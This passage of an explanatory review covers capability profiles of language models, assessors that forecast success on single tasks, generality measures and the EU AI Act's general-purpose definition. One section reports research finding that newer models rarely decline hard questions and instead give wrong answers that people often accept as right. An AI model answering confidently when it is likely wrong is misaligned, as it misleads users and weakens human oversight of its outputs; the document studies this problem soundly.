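Gains from size shrink among the largest models. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model scored only slightly higher than the second-largest on nearly all the scales. Average accuracy follows a similar pattern for Llama, rising by 18 points between 11 and 90 billion parameters but by only 4 between 90 and 405 billion. Accuracy gains could also slow because a benchmark has too few hard items, so the capability estimates are useful additional evidence. However, the comparison covers only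 two families, and the two largest Llama models differ in version as well as size. The one with 90 billion parameters can also process images.

The slopes of the curves also differ. They are steep for attention and for recognising the limits of one's knowledge, where most models have a capability between 3 and 4, and much flatter for the social sciences and humanities. With a slope of 2, a model has a 98% chance of success on questions two levels below its capability, but with a slope of 0.3 the chance is only 65%. On a scale with flat curves, even an accurate capability level does not reliably predict success on individual questions.

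Profiles can also help with the dispute over whether language models can reason. According to the Microsoft Research article *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second test is more demanding. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could conclude that the model can reason or that it can't, depending on the test. The *ADELE technical blog* sums up the team's view as "AI can reason, but only up to a point", and a profile estimates that point for each model.

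### How the curve is fitted

The method is weakest at the top of the scale. ADeLe has few very hard items, and the best models still solve a good share of those at level 5. These models' success curves often don't fall to 50% within the tested range, so the fitting procedure extends them beyond it. This is why some of the published capabilities are above 5.

Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary result to the data, 0% success at level 20, and give it half the total weight so that every curve eventually comes down. The assumption is reasonable because, by their rule about groups of people, finding someone who could solve a level 20 item would take far more people than have ever lived. But the choice of level 20 affects the results.

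Suppose a strong model's success rate falls along a logistic curve from 90% at level 1 to 75% at level 5. Extending that curve gives a capability of 9. Adding the imaginary point at level 20 and fitting the curve by least squares lowers the capability to about 7.8. Placing the point at level 10 instead lowers it to just under 6. All three results come from the same answers to the same questions, so a capability of 7 or 8 is partly a product of the method.

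Llama's value of 4.3 hardly depends on this choice. Its success rate at level 5 is already below 40%, and a curve that falls this fast is close to zero at level 20 anyway. Values within the tested range are therefore much more reliable than those above it.

Some models do not reach 50% success even at the bottom of the scale. Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 often repeated the question instead of answering it, so they could fail very easy items. Their curves could cross 50% below level 0, which would give a negative capability. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using the area under the curve from level 0 upward, which is almost the same as the 50% point for stronger models.

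Lucky guesses also raise the curves, because the fit has no guessing parameter. Zhou and colleagues give all the models the same items, which makes comparisons between models fairer. Comparisons between scales may still be skewed if some scales have more multiple-choice items than others.

### Newer models

The strongest model in the *Nature* article, o1, dates from December 2024. Microsoft reports that GPT-5 also improves on standard models, including in interpreting what users want, and that its performance declines as demands increase.

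*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post on LessWrong, tracks how the profiles change in later models. It reports almost entirely linear trends and no sign of sudden acceleration. The trend for volume is also linear, but its scale is logarithmic, so the length of the tasks models can handle grows exponentially. It also finds that in 2023–2024 models overtook good students aged 13 to 14 wherever a comparison was possible.

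According to the post, the lack of items above level 5 weakens its estimates for the most capable models. The imaginary point at level 20 affects these estimates most, so it is hard to tell a steady trend from a recent speed-up or slowdown. The post also covers only text without external tools and omits several model families, including Claude.

The obvious remedy would be a harder set of items. In May 2026, the project's website at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still offered version 1.0 of the collection and invited outsiders to add benchmarks and levels.

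### Profiles for workplace tasks

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues published profiles of six models as part of a method for deciding which work to give to AI. They began with a different set of capabilities from Zhou and colleagues, 18 in all, which left out school subjects and concentrated on memory, control of one's own thinking, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. Employers can usually take these for granted in adults but not in machines.

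GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the items. Their ratings hardly agreed on two capabilities, one of them attention, so Prunty and colleagues dropped both. They then merged the remaining 16 capabilities into eight because many items require several at once.

The two groups also interpret the levels differently. Zhou and colleagues treat level 4 as twice as demanding as level 2. Prunty and colleagues treat each level as e (about 2.7) times as difficult as the one below, so level 4 is about 7.4 times as difficult as level 2. They report capabilities on a logarithmic scale, where one extra unit of capability offsets one extra level of demand. The zero point of this scale depends on the intercept that all six models share, so a score of 4.3 on it doesn't mean the same as Llama's 4.3.

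Prunty and colleagues estimated the profiles with a measurement layout, which takes all of an item's demands into account at once. These are the averages for the six models:

| Capability | Items that require it | Accuracy on those items | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 99% | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 100% | 58.8% | 4.02 |
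| Information integration and control | 100% | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Most of the accuracies are nearly identical because most items require almost every capability. The estimated capabilities differ far more because they depend on which demands are high when a model fails. An average omits this information, but using it makes the estimates rely heavily on a still unproven formula for combining capabilities.

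The highest and lowest estimates in the table need particular caution. No item reaches level 5 on any of the eight merged capabilities, and few reach level 4, so the items can't show how far the models' knowledge of facts extends. The estimates for the three weakest capabilities are the hardest to separate from those for other capabilities.

All six models had similarly shaped profiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, was ahead mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the runner-up, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.37. The models differed much less in knowledge and language. The three OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini, were all small versions, so the results don't show which company's best model is stronger.

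Social cognition is covered here by roughly 8,200 items, far better coverage than ADeLe has for mind modelling. GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, did comparatively well on it. This is a reason not to assume that social skills depend on long reasoning. It doesn't refute the earlier finding that reasoning models are better at modelling other minds, because the two studies define the capability differently and test different models.

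To find out which capabilities jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six fields, from warehouses to customer service, and kept 410 responses. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their work. For each activity, the employee imagined building a "robot helper" and divided 100 points among the five capabilities the robot would need most. Planning, language and several kinds of memory received the most points for nearly every activity.

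A model's suitability for an activity is the average of its capabilities on the logarithmic scale, weighted by these points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. A simple overall ranking would therefore have led to much the same choice of model. Social activities were a partial exception. GPT-4o mini, for instance, rose to third place for building rapport.

Employers can't tell from the suitability scores whether even the best model is good enough, because employees rated how important a capability is, not how much of it the work requires. Planning may be equally important to a florist and an air traffic controller, but the controller needs far more of it. People may also overlook capabilities they use without noticing, such as object permanence, which few employees selected. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to try first.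 They would like to rate workplace tasks with the same rubrics as test items, so that employers could compare what a job requires with what a model can do.

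## Predictability: forecasting success on a single task

A capability profile describes a model in general, but someone who needs a contract checked wants to know whether the model will check that contract correctly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues, defines predictability as how far people can anticipate the key "validity indicators" of AI ecosystems, which measure whether an outcome is acceptable, such as performance or safety. For example, people can predict whether a summary will be accurate without predicting its exact words. An ecosystem can be as small as one person using one system for one task, or as large as the whole field of AI over several years.

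### A weaker system can be the safer choice

Suppose a law firm has 1,000 contracts to check. System A gets 90% of them right, and its 100 mistakes are scattered at random. System B gets 80% right, but its 200 mistakes are on the 200 contracts written before 1990. If the firm knows this, it can give B the 800 newer contracts, have lawyers read the old ones, and avoid all of B's mistakes. To find A's mistakes, the lawyers would have to read all 1,000 contracts.

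Whether B is better depends on the costs. If a lawyer charges £200 per contract, reading the old contracts costs £40,000. Using A without checks saves that money but leaves 100 mistakes, so B is cheaper only if the average mistake costs more than £400. That is plausible for contracts, but a company that recommends films would probably prefer A. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* claims only that the more predictable system is preferable if everything else is equal.

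Predictions also matter less when answers are easy to check. In IBM's *Large(r) language models*, engineer Bishwaranjan Bhattacharjee suggests asking how quickly one can fact-check a model rather than whether bigger models are better.

Predictability depends on the forecaster as well as the system, because a program trained on a model's past results can detect patterns that few users would guess.

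### The 2024 reliability study

Most people forecast a model's success from how hard a task seems to them. According to a university press release on AlphaGalileo, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted in 2022 that the mismatch between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for models might shrink over time. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, tested this prediction in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024).

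The researchers compared older and newer models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, an open model from the research project BigScience. The GPT models ranged from ada, a small version of GPT-3, to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Each model answered thousands of questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and transforming information, such as putting a list in alphabetical order. The researchers ranked the questions by how difficult people think they are. They also sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, such as when a model replies that it needs more information (Desmarais, 2024, *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*).

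Newer models were more accurate, but they improved mainly on questions that people find hard. They still made mistakes on the easiest ones, so users could not rely on them completely at any level of difficulty. Prompt wording also remained a problem, because a prompt that worked well on complex tasks could produce wrong answers on simple ones.

Avoidant answers became much rarer, with a large drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the share of wrong answers rose. People tend to avoid hard questions more often than easy ones, but the models did not. In an invented example with 100 questions, an older model gets 50 right and 10 wrong and avoids 40, while a newer one gets 70 right and 28 wrong and avoids 2. The newer model is 20 percentage points more accurate, but it makes nearly three times as many mistakes and rarely warns the user. "Less reliable" in the study's title refers to this kind of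 change, not to a fall in accuracy.

The study also asked volunteers to judge whether the models' answers were correct. They typically accepted between 10 and 40% of the wrong answers as right, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*. They did this even on questions they recognised as difficult, although they could answer "I'm not sure". Hernández-Orallo concluded that people "are not able to supervise these models". That is somewhat stronger than the figures support, since the volunteers typically accepted fewer than half of the wrong answers. But a hospital or a bank could not rely on a check that misses up to 40% of the errors.

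Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The examples, which they call anecdotal, show that the faults persisted but not how common they were. In the 2026 tests of addition and counting, leading models also failed at things people find easy. The models were asked to answer the addition questions with only a number, so those results can't show whether newer models are more willing to admit ignorance.

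Some errors may be impossible to foresee. The newsletter post *The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It* summarises research that separates a model's consistent errors from its random ones. According to this summary, larger models were more consistent on easy tasks but less consistent on the hardest ones. When models reasoned for longer, their errors became more random on every type of task, while accuracy barely changed. If a model answers the same question correctly on three attempts out of five, the best possible forecast for each attempt is a 60% chance of success, and nobody can tell which attempts will fail.

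### Assessors

The 2024 team recommended that developers improve their models on easy questions and program them to decline hard ones. Engadget doubts that companies will do the latter, because a chatbot that often admits ignorance would look less advanced. But a separate program can decline requests on the chatbot's behalf. Such a program needs an assessor, a model that predicts whether a given system will succeed on a given item before the system runs. Building one takes four steps:

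1. Run the system on many items and record which ones it gets right.
2. Describe each item by a set of features. These can be the text itself, numbers calculated from the text, or the item's demand levels.
3. Train a classifier to predict success or failure from the features.
4. Give the classifier a new item. It returns a probability of success.

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed set out the general idea in "Training on the test set: Mapping the system-problem space in AI" (2022). The title refers to training the assessor on test results, not the system being tested. Each result comes from one system attempting one problem. An assessor given descriptions of both could in principle forecast results for pairs that nobody has tried.

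Zhou and colleagues tried a simple version of this with the 15 models whose capability profiles they had measured. They trained one assessor on all the models' results, with the model's identity as an extra input, and its forecasts were about as good as those of 15 separate assessors. However, a new model's identity would not help the assessor forecast its results, so the assessor would need a description of the model, such as its capability profile.

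An assessor can reject a request before the system runs, for example by passing it to a person whenever the probability of success is below 90%. It can also route requests between models. If a small model has a 93% chance of success and a large one has a 96% chance at ten times the price, a user who needs 90% can save money by choosing the small one.

### Two ways to score a forecast

A good assessor gives higher probabilities of success to items the system will get right than to items it will get wrong. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure.

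Suppose a system gets three items right, with forecasts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two items wrong, with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2. This makes six pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher forecast in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect assessor scores 1. Ties count as half, so an assessor that always forecasts the system's average accuracy scores 0.5.

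An assessor's probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that when it forecasts 80%, the system should succeed about 80% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), Zhou and colleagues sort the forecasts into ten equal ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%. They find the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each range, then average the gaps, weighting each range by its number of items. Suppose an assessor forecasts 95% for 60 items, of which the system gets 51 (85%) right, and 35% for 40 items, of which it gets 14 (35%) right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

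Evaluators need to measure both AUROC and calibration. Halving every forecast would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration. Forecasting the average success rate for every item gives almost perfect calibration on familiar items, but doesn't help in choosing between them.

### Familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues compared three assessors for each of the 15 models. The first is a random forest that uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the level for logical reasoning above 3?" The second is also a random forest, but it uses text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, averaged over the whole question. The third is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that they trained further to predict success from the question's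 text.

They tested the assessors in three ways. For familiar tasks, they trained each assessor on nine tenths of the items and had it forecast the results on the rest, repeating this until it had covered every item. For new tasks, they left whole tasks out of the training. For new benchmarks, they left out whole benchmarks. The preprint of March 2025 gives these averages, in which more accurate models count for more:

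| Assessor | Familiar tasks: AUROC (ECE) | New tasks: AUROC (ECE) | New benchmarks: AUROC (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Text embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels and the fine-tuned model separate successes from failures equally well. The demand levels have an advantage on new material, where evaluators most need forecasts, and the embeddings do no better there than guessing. Zhou and colleagues think the two text-based assessors rely more on misleading features. For example, an assessor can learn that questions full of chemical names usually come from a benchmark the model does badly on, but this doesn't help it predict results on a law benchmark.

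Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* quotes the published article's conclusion that the method is "comprehensive, scalable and standardising". The results on new benchmarks support a more modest claim. An AUROC of 0.75 means that when a success is paired with a failure, the assessor gives the failure the higher forecast a quarter of the time, and the new benchmarks still consist of well-defined questions with checkable answers. However, mistakes in the demand ratings and in the grading of answers probably make the assessor look worse than it is.

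The demand-based assessor also takes only about four seconds per model to train on a laptop, while the fine-tuned Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor. But before it can forecast the result of a new request, a language model has to rate that request on 18 scales, one at a time. This could easily cost more than sending the request to a small model and looking at the answer. The assessor is therefore better suited to expensive systems, or to tasks where a wrong answer does harm.

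### What the forecasts rely on

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with fewer features to see which ones matter.

| Features | Familiar tasks (AUROC) | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most important | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

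The forecasts are nearly as good with six features, and a language model has to make only five ratings per item because software calculates unguessability. The last row is less encouraging, because much of the predictive power comes from how unusual and how long a question is and how easy it is to guess, none of which is a reasoning or knowledge demand. People rarely give a chatbot answer options, so unguessability would help much less in ordinary use. The third row suggests that the other 16 scales can largely make up for the loss.

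A random forest combines hundreds of small rules, so its forecasts are hard to explain even when its inputs are clear. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried a simple formula that compares a model's capability profile with an item's demand profile. For each scale, the formula subtracts the demand from the capability and uses the logistic curve to convert the difference into a chance of success. It then uses a type of average to combine these chances and the chance of guessing correctly into a single forecast.

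This version gives an explanation that anyone can follow, but it predicts less well than the random forest. Its AUROC across all the models was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the random forest on familiar tasks. Its calibration was also far worse, with an ECE of 0.11 instead of 0.01.

The reason may be that averaging lets high chances on some scales offset a low chance on another too much. Ignoring guessing, the system with capabilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 has chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88% on the four scales when it faces the item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues expect the system to fail because of the second scale, but the average that worked best in their tests gives a 57% chance of success. Multiplying the chances would give 7%. With 18 scales, a single serious weakness would affect the average even less.

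### Why reasoning models were harder to forecast

The drop on new benchmarks was much larger for reasoning models than for the others. It is easiest to see when comparing models with similar accuracy:

| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy | Familiar tasks (AUROC) | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion parameters | Yes | 70% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
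| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | No | 38% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | 35% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| o1 | Yes | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. The 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered, so a new benchmark can easily require one of them. The benchmarks also contain few very hard items, so the assessor's training data includes few cases in which high demands cause the best models to fail.

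The shortage of hard items is a reasonable explanation for o1, but it can't fully explain the results. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fails about as many items as GPT-4o, and the smallest DeepSeek model fails nearly two thirds of the items. Yet both are harder to forecast on new benchmarks than non-reasoning models with similar accuracy.

Randomness probably contributes, because Zhou and colleagues ran the reasoning models with settings that make their choice of words partly random, and turned this off for the other models. But randomness should make forecasts worse on familiar tasks too, and there the gap between GPT-4o and the 14-billion model is only 0.05, compared with 0.14 on new benchmarks. Demands therefore seem to affect a reasoning model's success differently from one benchmark to the next. For example, training in mathematics may make level 4 logic easy for the model in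 a contest problem but not in a legal text. Zhou and colleagues expect that training the assessor on a wider range of items would make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar ones.

### From forecasts to decisions

*PredictaBoard* (2025), which Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, introduces a benchmark for assessors, which measures how many requests have to be rejected to keep errors below a chosen limit. A company can use this to work out how many requests it can safely leave to a model, which it can't do with an AUROC.

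Suppose an assessor sorts 1,000 requests into three groups. The model gets 97% of the first 500 right, 80% of the next 300 and 40% of the last 200. If the company accepts everything, about 20% of the answers will be wrong. If it can tolerate 5%, it can accept the first group and about 67 requests from the second, and has to handle the other 433 another way. A better assessor would let it accept more requests without changing the model.

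PredictaBoard scores each model together with an assessor, so a less accurate model can score higher if its failures are easier to predict. This gives developers a reason to make their models more predictable as well as more accurate. The law firm choosing between systems A and B would also want both qualities.

*Scales++* (2025) instead uses demand levels to estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from a small sample of its items. Methods that use earlier models' results to choose the sample assume that new models will fail in similar ways. Scales++ chooses items by what they demand, so it can be used on a benchmark before any model has been tested on it. This saves money on testing, but the result is still an average, so it is a limited guide to whether a model will succeed on any single request.

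### Long tasks done by agents

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve interaction or adapting to events, so their results don't establish whether the forecasts would hold for agents' tasks. Success on these tasks is probably harder to forecast, for several reasons.

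Small errors in a forecast compound over many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one failure ruins it. If each step has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others, the whole task has a 61% chance. If the true chance per step is 98%, the task's chance is only 36%. An assessor that is wrong by one point on each step would be wrong by about 25 points on the task. Agents can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which makes this calculation too pessimistic. But an early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows.

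A task's demands may also be unknown at the start. A rater can read a whole exam question, but may not be able to tell from a bug report whether the fix will take one line or a week of investigation. What the agent has to do next also depends on what it has already done.

The software around the model, called the harness, also matters more. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, so an assessor trained on results from one harness could make very inaccurate predictions for another. Training data is also expensive, because an assessor needs results from many varied tasks and a single run of such a benchmark can cost over $20,000.

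Forecasting again after each step might help, because the assessor could use what the agent has found and what remains to be done. The company could stop the agent or call in a person when the predicted chance of success falls too low. The assessor would have to be trained on records of unfinished work and tested on tasks and harnesses not used in its training.

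## Generality, and when a model counts as general-purpose

A system's performance is easiest to predict if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing above it. Hernández-Orallo would call such a system completely general, whatever that level is. Other people use the word differently, and in the EU a company's legal duties can depend on whether its model has "significant generality".

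In everyday use, a general system can do many kinds of task. Psychologists who speak of general intelligence usually mean g, the single factor behind the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines generality as how evenly one system succeeds on all tasks up to the level of difficulty it can handle. By this definition, an assistant that reliably does all simple tasks but no harder ones is very general but not very capable.

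### The general factor describes a group

Researchers calculate the strength of g, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced, from differences between people. If everyone in a group had identical scores, there would be no differences to correlate, and so no g, even if every member excelled at every test. For the same reason, researchers can't calculate g for a single machine.

Adding systems to a group can also change the correlation between their test scores. Suppose three systems score 10, 20 and 30 on both a language test and a mathematics test, so the scores correlate perfectly. Someone then adds three copies of a program that scores 0 on language and 50 on mathematics. The correlation drops from 1 to −0.63, although the first three systems haven't changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn about this effect because programs are easy to copy.

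Test builders also tend to remove items that everybody or nobody solves, since these don't tell people apart. But evaluators need very easy items to detect a system that can prove theorems but loses count at 50. Even a strong g factor doesn't show that any one member of the group is general, since the group may include a few specialists. Similarly, the factors that researchers have extracted from language models' scores don't show that any one model is general.

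### Measuring how evenly one system succeeds

The 2021 measure needs only one system's characteristic curve. If ψ(h) is the system's success rate on items of difficulty h, its capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second quantity weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

The spread S and the generality Γ follow from these two:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 6. One agent always succeeds up to level 3 and never above it. Its capability is 3 and M is 3²/2 = 4.5, so its spread is √(9 − 9) = 0 and its generality is infinite. Another agent succeeds half the time at every level. Its capability is also 3, but M is ½ × 6²/2 = 9, so its spread is √(18 − 9) = 3 and its generality is 1/3. Both agents would score 50% on a test with the same number of items at each level.

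Two more agents with the same capability complete the picture:

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds up to level 3, never above | 3 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Success falls steadily from 100% at level 0 to 0% at level 6 | 3 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Succeeds half the time at every level | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Always fails up to level 3, always succeeds above | 3 | 4.24 | 0.24 | −1 |

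The last column has a fixed range, which makes it easier to compare tests with different scales of difficulty. To calculate it, one divides S² by Ψ(q − Ψ), the squared spread of an agent with the same capability that does equally well at every difficulty from 0 to q. If the result r is at most 1, normalised generality is √(1 − r), and otherwise it is −√(r − 1). (The published formula lacks this distinction, so it would require the square root of a negative number for the first two agents.)

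If the curve follows a normal distribution, the spread is its standard deviation, so it indicates how far from the capability level a system's unexpected successes and failures tend to lie. In the earlier example about choosing a threshold, the system that had a capability of 20 digits in addition has a spread of about 9 digits, and the system that had a capability of 18 digits has a spread of about 2. The first quite often fails at 12 digits or succeeds at 28, while the second almost never does. The second system's generality may matter more than two extra digits of capability to a user who wants to know which sums to check.

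However, low generality can have several causes. An evaluator can't tell from the curve alone whether the agent that succeeds half the time is guessing or has mastered only half of the subjects, and has to repeat items or compare subjects to find out.

A low generality score may also result from a poor difficulty measure. If an evaluator ranked the difficulty of sums by ink colour, even a perfectly regular system would have a flat curve and a normalised generality near 0. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept this, and treat a group's average generality as a sign of how much of its behaviour the difficulty measure explains.

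### People, rats and programs

They applied the measure to a wide range of existing and new results, including these:

| Test | Subjects | Average normalised generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series from the C-test | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted objects | People, macaques, neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
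| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying iris flowers | 419 classifiers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Atari video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |

In the letter series, two simple programs that look for arithmetic progressions reached high capabilities, between 11 and 12. But they solved some hard series of the kind they were built for and failed easy ones of other kinds, so they were less general than most of the people, which an average score would not have shown.

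The maze results show how individual generality differs from g. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in people's results, so there was no dominant general factor, but some individuals were still very general. About 13% of the participants did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones, perhaps because they followed a strategy that suits only some layouts.

The rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had met before, with up to 72 smells to remember. Researchers often summarise such a test by a "span", the number of correct answers before the first mistake, on the assumption that memory works well up to a limit and then fails. The rats' success declined only slightly as the number of smells grew, so their generality was low and a fixed limit looks doubtful.

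The rows of the table can't be meaningfully compared with each other. For the video games, the difficulty values came from the results themselves, so success was almost bound to fall as difficulty rose, which made high generality likely from the start. Object recognition covered only a narrow range of difficulties.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tentatively suggest that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. But when they reanalysed the experiment with Good and Evil, the Q-learning program was more general than the 20 people and had a similar capability. They did not test language models, saying only that they were reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks. Language models have since become far more capable, but their failures at counting and addition suggest that their generality may still be low on some measures of difficulty.

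### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman also proposed that g is weaker among more able people, which would suggest their talents are more specialised. Psychologists still dispute this idea, known as his law of diminishing returns. If something similar held for machines, developers might have to choose between more capable systems and more general ones.

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, asked whether the AI methods with the best performance are also the most general. He showed that researchers can look for positive correlations between tasks in AI results, as they do in human results. The 2021 study restated Spearman's law for individuals, as a claim that more capable subjects are less general. In 10 of its 13 analyses, the correlation between capability and generality was positive, though often close to zero. The clearest exception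 was in the iris data, and it disappeared with a different measure of difficulty.

These results give developers little reason to fear a trade-off, but they do not refute Spearman's original law, which concerns the strength of g in groups. The highest correlation, 0.92 for object recognition, is weak evidence for the opposite law because Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the narrow range of difficulties may have caused it.

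### Generality for a particular user

All of these measures leave out the person who uses the system. In *Your Prompt is My Command*, Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023) argue that a system's generality depends on who is using it, and should be judged by how well the system handles that person's tasks and way of prompting. They call this human-centred generality.

The same model can have different success rates for different users. Suppose it gets 95% of letters and 50% of tax forms right. Someone who asks for nine letters for every tax form gets a good result 90.5% of the time, while someone with the opposite mix gets one 54.5% of the time. A third person asks for the same mix as the first but types such brief notes that the model gets only 70% of the letters right, which lowers the overall rate to 68%.

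Human-centred generality is an average over a mix of requests, like a benchmark score, but the mix comes from a real person instead of a test builder. The result is therefore more relevant to that person but less useful to anyone else. It can also go out of date when the user learns to write better prompts or changes jobs. An employer could reasonably measure it for a group of staff before buying a system, but lawmakers can't use it to decide which models count as general-purpose, because a model has to have the same legal status for all its users.

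### The EU definition and the compute threshold

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is competent at many different tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

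The Act doesn't define how much generality is significant. One of its recitals (introductory passages that guide interpretation) suggests that a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use computing power instead. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above the threshold may, in exceptional cases, not qualify if it lacks significant generality, and a model below it may still qualify.

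Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm comparison, notes that an earlier draft proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP and treated the criterion as a presumption that companies could rebut. The final version raises the threshold to 10²³ FLOP and treats the criterion as only an indication. Even so, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be.

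A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 70 billion parameters after about 240 billion. A small model trained on enough data can therefore have the same status as a much larger one.

### Testing four domains

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose measuring what the model can do. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and Hernández-Orallo is one of the four co-authors. Their procedure has four steps:

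1. Decide exactly what to test, including any tools the model may use.
2. Exclude models that can't take instructions for varied tasks.
3. Measure the model's capability in four domains, using the annotated items from ADeLe.
4. Combine the four results and compare them with a threshold.

The four domains are attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues chose them from 14 abilities that Hernández-Orallo and others had used to study jobs. They left out abilities such as moving a body, which a model doesn't need for most intellectual work. They also left out social understanding and planning, and they concede that a different selection may be defensible.

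A model can take the tests in whichever medium it handles best, such as text or speech, but some media make reasoning hard to show. For example, an image generator trained with more than 10²³ FLOP meets the Commission's criterion, yet it might struggle to show by drawing that it can follow a logical argument.

The choice of average determines how much a weak domain matters. Suppose a model has levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1 in four domains. The arithmetic mean is 4, the geometric mean is 3.3 and the harmonic mean is 2.5. With a threshold of 3.5, the model would count as general-purpose only by the arithmetic mean. Regulators could instead set a threshold for each domain and require, for example, three passes out of four, in which case this model would qualify.

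Burden and colleagues tried the averages on the 15 language models whose profiles Zhou and colleagues had measured. These are some of the results:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 |
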